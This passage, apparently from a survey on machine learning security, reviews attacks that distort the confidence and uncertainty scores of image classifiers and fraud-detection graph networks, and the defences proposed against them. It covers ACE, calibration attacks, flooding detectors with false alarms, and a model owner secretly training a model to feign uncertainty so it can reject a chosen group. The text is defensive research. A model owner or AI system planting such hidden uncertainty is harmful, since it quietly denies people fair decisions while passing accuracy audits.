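An attacker who knows the true classes can do more damage by raising uncertainty on correct answers and lowering it on wrong ones. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced such an attack, called ACE ("attack on confidence estimation"). ACE takes one step along the sign of the confidence gradient, in a direction that depends on whether the network was right. If the step changes the network's answer, ACE halves the step size and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the answer, ACE leaves the picture as it was.

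They give the example of a lender that approves only the applicants its model most confidently expects to repay. An attacker trying to bankrupt the lender could make the model confident about applicants who will default. If the lender monitored only the model's accuracy, it would see nothing wrong.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, without giving the attacker the target network's parameters. The attacker computed gradients on ten other networks and queried the target only for its predicted label. They measured the damage by averaging the error rate among accepted pictures over every possible threshold. The table gives this average at three budgets, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The last column is the network's overall error rate, which is also the expected result if the score ordered the pictures at random.

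| Network | No attack | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.0% | 14.2% | 43.7% | 45.7% | 24.0% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 6.9% | 7.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% | 22.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0% | 10.4% | 23.7% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 21.0% | 36.0% | 22.9% |
| VGG16 | 8.1% | 9.4% | 20.8% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

At the largest budget, using confidence to decide which answers to accept was worse than choosing at random for all five networks. ResNet50 did much worse than the others at 0.005, probably because the attacker's ten networks were also ResNet50s. The other rows better show what an attacker could do without knowing the target's design. The smallest budget is about an eighth of the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so rounding would erase the change when the attacker saved the picture.

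After ACE attacked EfficientNetB0 with full access to the network and a budget of 0.005, nearly all of the network's 20% most confident answers were wrong. The network misclassified only about 22% of all the pictures, so the attack had moved most of the network's mistakes to the top of the confidence ranking.

Ensembles and dropout helped a little. Against an ensemble of five ResNet50s, an attacker who also used ResNet50s raised the average error rate from 6.4% to 27.9% at a budget of 0.005, compared with 43.7% for a single network. Larger ensembles were more resistant. Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout, not with a single network, so their findings don't conflict with this. The number of dropout passes made no difference to the attack. At larger budgets, attacking the network with dropout switched off did more damage than directly attacking the entropy of the dropout passes.

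They also attacked SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to refuse to answer. On CIFAR-10, one version accepted 64.8% of pictures and misclassified only 0.12% of those. An attack with a budget of 0.005 made it accept practically all of its mistakes, raising the error rate among accepted pictures to 7.96%. The network misclassified 5.17% of all pictures, so accepting every mistake would have produced a rate of 7.98%.

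The attacker's main difficulty is knowing the true classes. Galil and El-Yaniv note that a more accurate model could supply them, and that some attackers don't need them. Someone trying to bankrupt the lender might raise confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

### Four attacks on calibration

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a network gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap for that group is 0.2.

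Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four ways to increase this error without changing the predicted class. With *p̂*ₖ as the probability of the predicted class *k*, their under-confidence and over-confidence attacks minimise, respectively,

$$\hat p_k(x') - \max_{j\ne k}\hat p_j(x') \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\hat p_k(x')$$

The maximum miscalibration attack, like ACE, lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones. The random confidence attack picks a random target confidence for each picture and moves the model's confidence towards it. The random attack usually does less damage, but the resulting confidences look more natural.

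They built these attacks on Square Attack, which searches for changes by querying the network and needs its output probabilities but not its parameters. Their version keeps a change only if it improves the objective and leaves the class the same. These are the results for a ResNet-50, which was 88.1% accurate on CIFAR-100 and 97.2% accurate on a set of German road signs:

| Attack | CIFAR-100 calibration error | CIFAR-100 average confidence | Road signs calibration error | Road signs average confidence |
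|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | 0.019 | 0.980 |
| Under-confidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 0.396 | 0.591 |
| Over-confidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 0.029 | 0.998 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 0.597 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.399 | 0.599 |

On CIFAR-100, the attacks needed between 16 and 74 queries per image on average. Obadinma and colleagues found them highly effective at low noise levels, such as 0.05. That is about 13/255, which is more than the 8/255 common in tests on small photographs.

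Calibration error is a poor measure of harm to a detector, so the over-confidence attack looks almost harmless in the table. If a network that is right 97.2% of the time gives every answer 100% confidence, its calibration error is only 0.028, but a confidence threshold would accept every mistake. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the attack reduced the calibration error from 0.035 to 0.028 because the network had been slightly under-confident before.

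In theory, the maximum miscalibration attack could do still more damage. With accuracy *q* and *K* classes, the worst case gives every wrong answer a confidence of 1 and every right answer a confidence of 1/*K*. The calibration error is then

$$(1-q) + q\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big) = 1-\frac{q}{K}$$

which is 0.991 for the CIFAR-100 network, compared with the observed 0.606. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited number of steps. The under-confidence objective may also contribute, because it reaches its minimum as soon as two classes tie. If those two share all the probability, confidence stays at 0.5, far above 1/100.

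The AUROC can miss this kind of damage too. Suppose three correctly classified pictures score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, two misclassified ones score 0.50 and 0.60, and *τ* is 0.3. If an attacker adds 0.4 to every score, the order stays the same and the AUROC is still 1, but the detector flags all five pictures. The maximum miscalibration attack changes the order, so it would lower the AUROC.

### False alarms on demand

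Lowering a model's confidence took fewer queries than raising it. Obadinma and colleagues took CIFAR-100 images that a ResNet-50 classified with about 90% confidence and tried to move the confidence by 10 percentage points. Lowering it took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it took 36.5. For a vision transformer, the averages were 20 and 884.

Part of this difference comes from measuring confidence as a probability. In a two-class network, lowering confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the gap between the two logits by 0.81, while raising it to 0.99 changes the gap by 2.4, and no finite gap gives a probability of exactly 1. The difference was much smaller starting from 80% confidence, where attacks on the ResNet needed 6.5 queries to lower confidence and 9.8 to raise it.

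Raising uncertainty is not always easy, though. In a small regression example in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, the attacker tried to quadruple the variance of a prediction for a point in the middle of the training data. The attack did not reach this target because it would have had to move the point well outside the data. With a classifier, the attacker can move the point a shorter distance, to a decision boundary.

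An attacker who moves an input toward a decision boundary may also push it across, which changes the answer. In *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil increased dropout variance and found that this caused wrong answers about as effectively as attacking the loss. An attacker who wants the answer to stay right therefore has to check the class at each step, as ACE and the calibration attacks do.

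If the attack succeeds, the detector is right that somebody tampered with the picture, but the classifier's answer was also right, and rejecting it gives the attacker what they wanted. Suppose a system receives 100,000 clean pictures a day, flags 1% of them, or about 1,000, and has enough reviewers for 1,500 alarms. An attacker who adds 2,000 pictures that all trigger the detector brings the total to about 3,000, so half of the alarms go unreviewed. False alarms already outnumber real ones when attacks are rare, and the extra load gives the operators another reason to raise *τ*.

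Fraud detection may be open to the same tactic. Many fraud detection systems represent accounts as nodes in a graph and transactions as links between them. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraudster who makes transactions with both honest and fraudulent accounts. The system still labels the account as fraud, but its confidence might fall from 99% to 60%, which is too low for automatic action, so a person has to review it. A fraudster whose account the system already labels as legitimate could instead link it to highly trusted accounts, raising the system's confidence in the wrong label.

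Dang and colleagues developed attacks of this kind for an attacker with full access to the network. When they applied the earlier under-confidence objective to graphs, many attacks failed without making any change. A graph attack has to add or remove whole links, and a single link could change the label, especially when confidence was already around 0.55. They also objected that narrowing the gap between the top two classes doesn't produce the greatest uncertainty, which requires an even split of probability among all the classes.

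Their version pushes the whole prediction towards that even split. It chooses mainly links that are unlikely to change the label, and if the label does change, the attack switches to restoring it. It also keeps several partial attacks as candidates instead of committing to the best link at each step. They report large increases in calibration error while accuracy stays the same.

They also argue that more accurate networks and datasets with more classes are more vulnerable. For under-confidence attacks, this follows partly from how they measure vulnerability. If every prediction's confidence fell to 1/*K*, the calibration error would be *q* − 1/*K*, which increases with both the accuracy *q* and the number of classes *K*. A more accurate network can therefore show a larger calibration error even if its confidence is no easier to change.

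### Attackers without the model's parameters

Hiding the output probabilities would stop the query attacks of Obadinma and colleagues as published, because those attacks need the exact confidence after each change. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack would still work, since it needs only the predicted label and some networks of the attacker's own. Even a system that returns only an answer or a rejection reveals which side of the threshold *τ* each picture is on.

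Changes made for one network also affect others, but less strongly. Obadinma and colleagues altered CIFAR-100 images to lower a vision transformer's confidence, then tested a ResNet on them. The ResNet's average confidence fell from 0.916 to 0.780 with Square Attack and to 0.729 with PGD. Averaging the two networks' predictions didn't remove the effect, as the pair's average confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.708 with Square Attack and to 0.637 with PGD.

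*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* tested attackers with partial knowledge of a model that predicts wine quality. The attacker tried to change the whole predicted distribution, including its spread. The attacker had either a different network design from the target model's, a third of the training data, or only 7 of the 11 measurements. Most of these attacks transferred well to the target model. The attack became much weaker only when the attacker had the 7 least informative measurements.

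Other kinds of detector may still detect these attacks. Obadinma and colleagues tested three that look for unusual patterns in a network's internal features or in the frequencies of an image. On CIFAR-100, their AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 against the ordinary Square Attack, but fell to 0.54–0.90 against the under-confidence version and 0.52–0.78 against the over-confidence version. The over-confidence version of PGD was much easier to detect, with AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.97. So the claim that calibration attacks are hard to detect is better supported for Square Attack than for over-confidence attacks that follow the network's gradients.

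### Uncertainty added by the model's owner

The person who trains a model may also manipulate its uncertainty. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes an attack called Mirage, in which the owner trains a model to be uncertain about inputs from a chosen region. In one demonstration, the researchers trained a regression model with an extra penalty that pushed its predicted variance towards 4 for inputs between −3 and −2. Its uncertainty rose sharply in that interval and stayed accurate elsewhere.

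*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the same attack on classifiers, where the owner lowers confidence in the chosen region but keeps the correct label. It also proves, under mild assumptions about the network's structure, that weights with this behaviour always exist. A lender could use such a model to turn away a group of applicants by claiming their cases were too uncertain, and an audit that checked only accuracy would miss it. A test for altered inputs would also miss it, because the lender would not need to change any applicant's data.

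## Defences that make low uncertainty harder to fake

Some defences hide the network's confident errors without removing them, usually by adding randomness to the score. Others train the network to be unsure on inputs near clean pictures, so that fewer confident errors exist within the attacker's perturbation budget. A better search can still find the errors that the first kind of defence hides, but not those that training has removed.

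### Adding randomness to the score

The dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner attacked gives every unit in a layer the same probability of being switched off. In *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019) instead chose the probabilities separately for each picture to minimise its uncertainty. They reasoned that this would bring more clean pictures under the detection threshold. They expected adversarial pictures to be less stable, so that no choice of probabilities would lower their uncertainty as much.

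The detector first runs the picture through the full network and records the activations. For each layer, it calculates the sampling probabilities that minimise that layer's contribution to the variance of the output. It draws units from the layer *C* times with replacement and keeps every unit it has drawn at least once. A unit with probability *p* on each draw therefore stays on with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*C*. With 100 draws, that is 63% for *p* = 0.01 and 99.4% for *p* = 0.05. After 20 random passes, the detector flags the picture if the mutual information of the predictions exceeds the threshold.

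These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 against attacks that ignored the detector:

| Attack | Budget | Uniform dropout | Minimised uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10/255 | 0.770 | 0.819 |
| FGSM | 20/255 | 0.810 | 0.887 |
| BIM | 10/255 | 0.696 | 0.670 |
| BIM | 20/255 | 0.680 | 0.656 |
| Momentum iterative | 10/255 | 0.696 | 0.744 |
| Momentum iterative | 20/255 | 0.765 | 0.810 |
| Carlini-Wagner | none fixed | 0.788 | 0.816 |
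| All seven combined | mixed | 0.717 | 0.760 |

The new method did better than dropout except against BIM. Sheikholeslami and colleagues tuned the sampling settings for each attack, so most rows show results for a defender who knows which attack to expect. The last row shows results for a single setting used against all seven attacks.

They also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to raise the loss while lowering the variance of *R* random predictions *ŷ*ᵣ around their mean *ȳ*:

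$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L(x+\delta, y) - \frac{\mu}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\|\hat y_r(x+\delta)-\bar y(x+\delta)\|^2$$

They used 50 random passes and three values of *μ* from 0.01 to 1, on photographs of cats and dogs. Adding the variance term lowered the attack's success rate for every detector, and they took this as a sign of robustness.

But the attack took only a single FGSM step. Even without the variance term, FGSM at a budget of 10 lowered the classifier's accuracy on these photographs only from 94.5% to 74.9%, while the momentum iterative method lowered it to 12.9%. A single step also rules out a two-stage attack. The test therefore gives little information about a determined attacker. Sheikholeslami and colleagues say that a full attack would be hard to derive because the sampling probabilities depend on the altered picture. This makes the gradient harder to compute,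 but Tramèr and colleagues got past several such obstacles by approximating it.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) examine random variation in the network's hidden layers instead of its output. They run a picture through a Bayesian network several times and record the values of the units in selected layers. They then measure the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of these values and the distribution for training pictures of the predicted class. This distance is the average amount the values would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. A logistic regression then uses the distances to classify the picture as adversarial or not.

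Li and colleagues prove that random weights make the gap between clean and attacked outputs at least as large as fixed weights do, provided that a first-order approximation holds and the weights vary symmetrically around their mean. The proof compares the two kinds of network under the same perturbation, but an attacker can choose a different one for each. They also report reasonable performance against attacks customised for the detector. The choice of layers is a weak point because they made it using examples of attacks, and different attacks show up in different layers. On CIFAR-10, PGD images stood out mainly in the deeper layers and Carlini-Wagner images in some of the early ones. A new attack might therefore leave traces in layers the detector doesn't check.

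Randomness forces the attacker to change the picture more, as it did with dropout, but an attacker who knows the network can still average over random draws. Randomness can even help an attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly. If a detector makes a fresh draw each time and misses the picture 20% of the time, the chance that it misses at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

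### Prior Networks

A different approach is to train the network to report high uncertainty on attacked pictures. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, did this with a network that expresses its own uncertainty in a single pass, without dropout or an ensemble. For each class *k*, a Prior Network outputs a positive number *α*ₖ. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. It plays the same role as the set of predictions from an ensemble. The average prediction is

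$$\bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0=\sum_k \alpha_k$$

and *α*₀ measures how tightly the imagined predictions cluster around that average. A large *α*₀ means little disagreement and low mutual information.

The defender can thus specify how much uncertainty the network should output. In the ten-class example in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019), the target for a clean picture is *α* = 101 for the right class and 1 for each of the others. The right class then has an average probability of 0.92, and the mutual information is 0.035 nats. For an attacked picture, the target is 2 for the right class and 1 for each of the others. The right class still has the highest average probability, 0.18, but the mutual information rises about tenfold, to 0.34 nats.

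The training loss adds up the distances between the network's Dirichlet distribution and these targets:

$$\mathcal L = \mathrm{KL}\big[p(\pi\,|\,x)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\beta_{\text{clean}})\big] + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\pi\,|\,x')\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\beta_{\text{attacked}})\big]$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, *π* is a list of class probabilities, and *γ* sets the weight of the attacked pictures. The 2018 version put the two distributions in the opposite order, which caused trouble with ambiguous pictures. For a digit that could equally be a 1 or a 7, the old loss pushes the network to cover both answers by lowering *α*₀, which makes an ordinary digit look like an unfamiliar input. The new loss averages the targets, giving 51 for each of the two classes, so *α*₀ stays high. On CIFAR-10, networks trained without attacked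 pictures had an error rate of 14.7% with the old order and 7.5% with the new one.

Malinin and Gales measured security by a joint success rate, the share of attacks that both change the answer and get past the detector. They set the threshold so that this rate equals the share of clean pictures that the detector rejects. If every attack changes the answer and the attacked pictures have the same uncertainty as clean ones, the rate is 0.5. A rate above 0.5 means that the detector rejects clean pictures more often than attacked ones.

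In 2018, a Prior Network trained on FGSM pictures was tested on CIFAR-10 against attacks that ignored the detector. Against an ordinary network and against dropout, BIM and the momentum iterative method reached joint success rates above 90%, at a threshold where the detector would also have rejected more than 90% of clean pictures. Against the Prior Network, the rate peaked at 15%. The Prior Network's error rate on clean pictures was 8.2%, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary network, so the training reduced accuracy only slightly.

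Malinin and Gales designed an attack for adversaries who know about the detector. It swaps the probabilities of the two most likely classes, which changes the answer but not the entropy. Against a Prior Network, the 2018 attack swapped the *α* values so that *α*₀ and the mutual information would also stay the same. With a budget of 40 and up to 100 iterations, the attack produced the wanted class almost every time on an ordinary network but only 40% of the time on the Prior Network trained on attacks. They concluded that adversarial attacks were not a great security concern with the right measures of uncertainty, though they also called for stronger attacks.

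Malinin and Gales's later work weakens that result. In 2019 they found that swapping the *α* values, as they had done to test the 2018 Prior Networks, was harder to optimise and produced a less aggressive attack than swapping the probabilities. When they swapped the probabilities and ran 1,000 iterations, the joint success rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.25 for the new Prior Network and 0.5 for each of an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and dropout. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was more modest. They claim only that their training makes a successful attack take much more computation.

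Even that claim depends on the attack. The stronger objective fixes the class probabilities but not *α*₀, and the detector's score depends on both. If the average prediction matches the clean target above, the mutual information can still range from nearly 0 to 0.46 nats, depending on *α*₀. The attack therefore doesn't directly optimise for passing the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues' selective attack, aimed at mutual information, would be a better test. A joint success rate of 0.25 also implies that the detector rejects a quarter of all clean pictures, and the attacker would do better at a false positive rate of 1%.

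Malinin and Gales found that adversarial images generated using one Prior Network failed completely against another trained from a different random initialisation. This is only weak evidence that Prior Networks can resist an attacker with limited knowledge, because they did not optimise the images to transfer between networks.

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues later attacked several networks of this type in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). They concluded that the uncertainty estimates were not robust for detecting wrong answers, adversarial pictures or unfamiliar inputs. Training on attacks helped only a little, while a form of smoothing with random noise helped more.

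### Confidence that falls with distance

Ordinary adversarial training, the method Mądry and colleagues used, trains the network to classify attacked pictures correctly. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that this teaches the network to be confident everywhere within the training budget (the largest change to a picture allowed in training) and gives it no guidance beyond that limit. An attacker can then often find confident errors just outside the budget. Their method trains the network to become less confident as a picture moves away from the original, in the hope that confidence will stay low beyond the budget.

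For each attacked picture *x* + *δ*, the training target mixes the right answer with an even split over all *K* classes:

$$\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\, e_y + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1-\min\big(1,\ \|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

Here *e*_y gives all the probability to the right class, and *ρ* sets how fast confidence should fall. With ten classes and *ρ* = 10, the target for the right class is 1 on the clean picture, 0.64 when the change uses 5% of the budget, 0.41 at 10% and 0.15 at 25%. At the full budget it is 0.1, the same as for every other class. Half of each training batch is clean pictures, so that the network still learns to classify them confidently.

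The attack used in training also differs from PGD's usual goal. Instead of lowering the probability of the right class, it maximises the probability of whichever wrong class can reach the highest value:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{k\ne y}\ p_k(x+\delta)$$

This is the right objective for attacking a detector that rejects low-confidence inputs, because such a detector accepts confident wrong answers. The network therefore trains against an attacker who knows the detector.

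Stutz and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two points of different classes that lie exactly *ε* apart, the first of which appears 30% of the time. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the model to predict one class confidently throughout a region that contains a real example of the other. The model therefore misclassifies the rarer point, which gives an error rate of 30%. Their method classifies both points correctly as long as *λ*(*ε*) is below 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and their formula sets *λ*(*ε*) to zero.

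In their tests, they set the threshold so that the detector rejected at most 1% of the clean pictures that the network classified correctly. For each type of budget, they ran seven attacks that maximised confidence, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 iterations, and counted a picture as broken if any run succeeded. They report that the network, although trained only on L∞ attacks, withstood larger L∞ changes and attacks with L2, L1 and L0 budgets better than networks with ordinary adversarial training did. It was also more accurate on clean pictures. Rejecting low-confidence answers also helped the ordinary adversarially trained networks.

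This adaptive test is much more thorough than those of the randomised detectors or Prior Networks. But the training makes the network's output almost flat near the edge of the budget, so the gradient gives an attacker little direction there. The attacks may then fail even if a confident error exists somewhere else in the budget. Stutz and colleagues tried to guard against this by adding backtracking to the optimiser and including attacks that don't use gradients.

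The method also makes false alarms easy to produce. The network has learned to lose confidence when a picture is changed slightly, so an attacker can make the detector reject a correctly classified picture with a small change. A change of a tenth of the budget should bring the confidence down to about 0.4. Accidental changes such as blur or compression may have a similar effect. A defender worried about under-confidence attacks would therefore prefer ordinary adversarial training, which teaches the network to give the same answer when the picture is changed.

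### Adversarial training and the uncertainty span

Ledda and colleagues asked whether ordinary adversarial training also protects the uncertainty score, although nobody designed it for that purpose. They start with a two-class problem in which a picture belongs to class A with probability *z*. With unlimited data, standard training leads the network to output *z*. In adversarial training, they assume that the attacker can always shift the output by *β* in the harmful direction, so the network's output *α* for class A on the clean picture has to minimise

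$$-z\ln(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

which is closer to an even split than *z* is. For *z* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.2, the network outputs 0.74, and its entropy on the clean picture rises from 0.325 to 0.573 nats. This is their theorem: an adversarially trained network is at least as uncertain as a standard one.

They infer that, in a two-class problem, a network whose answers are hard to change is also hard to make fully uncertain, because entropy is highest only at the decision boundary. They also infer that an attacker who wants very low entropy must reduce it by more, because the network starts from a higher value.

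The second inference is weaker than the first, because higher scores on clean pictures force the defender to raise the threshold too. Protection depends on how far an attacker can move the score, which the theorem doesn't cover because it takes *β* as given. Training therefore has to reduce *β* to protect the detector. In the example above, if the attacker can also shift the output by 0.2 in the other direction, the output can range from 0.54 to 0.94 and the entropy from 0.690 down to 0.227. If training reduces *β* to 0.05, the output is 0.86 and the entropy stays between 0.486 and 0.303. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium.

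They measured the uncertainty span of 23 adversarially trained networks from the public RobustBench collection, using entropy as the score. They attacked 8,000 pictures from each dataset with 150 PGD steps, at budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows some of the networks. "Robust accuracy" is the share of pictures that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest known attacks.

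| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean span (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addepalli 2022, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 |
| Peng 2023, RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 |
| Engstrom 2019, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 |
| Xu 2023, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 |
| Liu 2023, ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 |
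| Engstrom 2019, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 |

The greatest possible span is 2.303 nats on CIFAR-10 and 6.908 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. So an attacker could move the score by between a seventh and two fifths of the full scale. Ledda and colleagues found only a slight correlation between robust accuracy and a narrow span. On CIFAR-10, the Xu network had the widest span but was much more robust than the Addepalli network, which had one of the narrowest. The Addepalli network is unusually uncertain about everything, and its accuracy was well above its confidence even after an over-confidence attack.

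Another network had a span of only 0.149, but Ledda and colleagues marked the result as unreliable. That network is known to give attackers useless gradients, so PGD probably failed to find the extremes.

They also repeated the test with unfamiliar pictures, mixing 8,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with 800 from CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had not learned. They used over-confidence attacks to make the unfamiliar pictures look familiar. For five of six networks, the AUROC of entropy fell from 0.82–0.84 without an attack to 0.64–0.68 at 8/255. For the Xu network, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which is worse than chance. The same attack did less damage when the unfamiliar pictures were MNIST digits, lowering the Xu network's AUROC only from 0.94 to 0.91.

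The Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues tested with altered house numbers did much worse. Adversarial training seems to protect the score better than more accurate Bayesian inference does, though the two experiments used different unfamiliar pictures and different measures. An AUROC of 0.68 is too low for a detector that must rarely raise false alarms. The experiments also measured only how far entropy moves, without requiring a wrong answer, so they don't show how uncertain these networks are about the roughly 30% to 50% of CIFAR-10 pictures that an attacker can still make them misclassify.

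### Certified limits on confidence

All the defences so far rely on attacks having failed. A certified bound instead proves that no change within a given radius can make the network confident of a wrong class. Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a bound. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel of each copy, and lets the network classify them all. The share of copies that it assigns to class *k*, written *g*ₖ(*x*), serves as the confidence in that class. For any change *δ*,

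$$g_k(x+\delta)\ \le\ \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(g_k(x)\big) + \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The bound holds for any network, because the noisy copies of *x* and of *x* + *δ* come from two overlapping clouds. If *δ* is small compared with *σ*, the clouds nearly coincide and the votes can't differ much. The worst case is a network whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to *δ*.

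Suppose *σ* is 0.25, there are two classes, and 2% of the noisy copies of a clean picture are misclassified. An L2 change of 0.25 can raise the wrong class's share of the votes to at most 14.6%, a change of 0.5 to at most 47.9%, and a change of 0.75 to at most 82.8%. No change smaller than 0.51 can alter the answer. If the detector also rejects every picture whose leading class has less than 90% of the votes, no change smaller than 0.83 can produce a wrong answer that the detector accepts, which extends the guarantee by about 60%.

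The guaranteed radius can be at most twice the radius within which the answer is safe. The detector has to accept the clean picture, so its threshold can't be higher than the clean confidence, which is 98% here. At exactly that threshold, the guaranteed radius would reach its maximum of 1.03.

The same bound also limits false alarms, but over a shorter distance. In the example, the right class is certain to keep at least 90% of the votes only for changes up to 0.19. Raising the threshold would shorten that distance further, so strengthening protection against confident errors weakens protection against false alarms.

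These radii are small. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the guarantee of 0.83 covers an L∞ budget of only 3.8/255. More noise would extend the guarantee, but the network would make more mistakes on clean pictures because it would have to classify noisier copies of them. The defender must also estimate the vote shares from a finite number of copies. If all 100 copies get the same class, the defender can be 99.9% sure only that the other classes' true share is below 6.7%. With 1,000 copies the limit falls to 0.7%, but each picture then needs 1,000 passes through the network.

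### From a detector to a classifier

The factor of two in the smoothing example also applies beyond smoothing. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any detector that is reliable at distance *ε* can be turned into a classifier that is reliable at distance *ε*/2, without further training data.

The detector here is the whole system, which either returns a class or rejects the input. Tramèr calls it robust on a picture *x* at distance *ε* if it meets two conditions:

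- it accepts *x* itself and classifies it correctly;
- for every picture within *ε* of *x*, it either returns the correct class or rejects the picture.

Without the first condition, a system that rejected everything would count as robust. The new classifier receives a picture *x̂* that an attacker may have changed by up to *ε*/2. It runs the detector on *x̂* and, if the detector accepts, returns the predicted class of *x̂*. Otherwise, it searches all pictures within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's predicted class. If there is none, it guesses.

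The proof has two steps. The search can't come up empty, because the clean original *x* lies within *ε*/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different accepted picture *x′* first, but by the triangle inequality

$$d(x,x')\ \le\ d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

so *x′* is within *ε* of the original. There the detector returns only the correct class or a rejection. Since it accepted *x′*, the class is correct. The new classifier is therefore right on every picture on which the detector is robust.

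Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one, by choosing the valid message closest to what arrived.

Tramèr also proved the converse. A defender with a classifier that is robust at *ε*/2 can build a detector for distance *ε*. The detector rejects an input if any picture within *ε*/2 of it gets a different class. Suppose it accepted an altered picture with a wrong class. Then every picture within *ε*/2 of the altered one would get that wrong class, including the point halfway between it and the original. But the halfway point is also within *ε*/2 of the original, where the classifier is supposed to be right. A serious drawback is that the detector also rejects clean pictures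 near a boundary. If the classifier's robust accuracy is 79%, the detector correctly accepts only 79% of clean pictures.

The reduction doesn't rule out a practical detector, because the classifier it builds from one may be far too slow to use. If a CIFAR-10 picture stores each of its 3,072 values as a whole number from 0 to 255, a budget of 4 allows about 9³⁰⁷², or 10²⁹³¹, candidates to search. A search that follows gradients is faster but may miss a picture the detector accepts.

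Tramèr proposes the result as a test of plausibility. Years of research on robust classifiers have produced little sign that extra computation at prediction time makes them more robust, and much evidence that the amount of training data limits their robustness. The reduction needs no more data than the detector did. So a claim about a detector that implies a record-breaking classifier deserves the same suspicion as a direct claim to have built one. The argument's strength depends on that view of computation, which was a judgement about the research of the time and not part of the proof.

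### Comparing detection claims with robust-accuracy records

Applying the test requires adding up all the ways the system can fail. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gets 8% of clean pictures wrong, its detector rejects 5% of clean pictures, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can evade the detector on 10%. The system fails on at most 23% of pictures, so the reduction gives a classifier with at least 77% robust accuracy at 4/255. According to Tramèr, the best robust accuracy at that budget in 2021, without extra training data, was about 79%. A detector that stops 90% of attacks at 8/255 would therefore imply a classifier close to the best of the time.

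Tramèr revisited 14 published detectors on three datasets and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. None of the papers mentioned this implication, and later attacks broke many of these detectors completely. The claims for certified defences, by contrast, were consistent with the reduction. A certified detector for CIFAR-10 published in 2021 had a provable error rate within 3% of the rate obtained by turning the best certified classifier into a detector.

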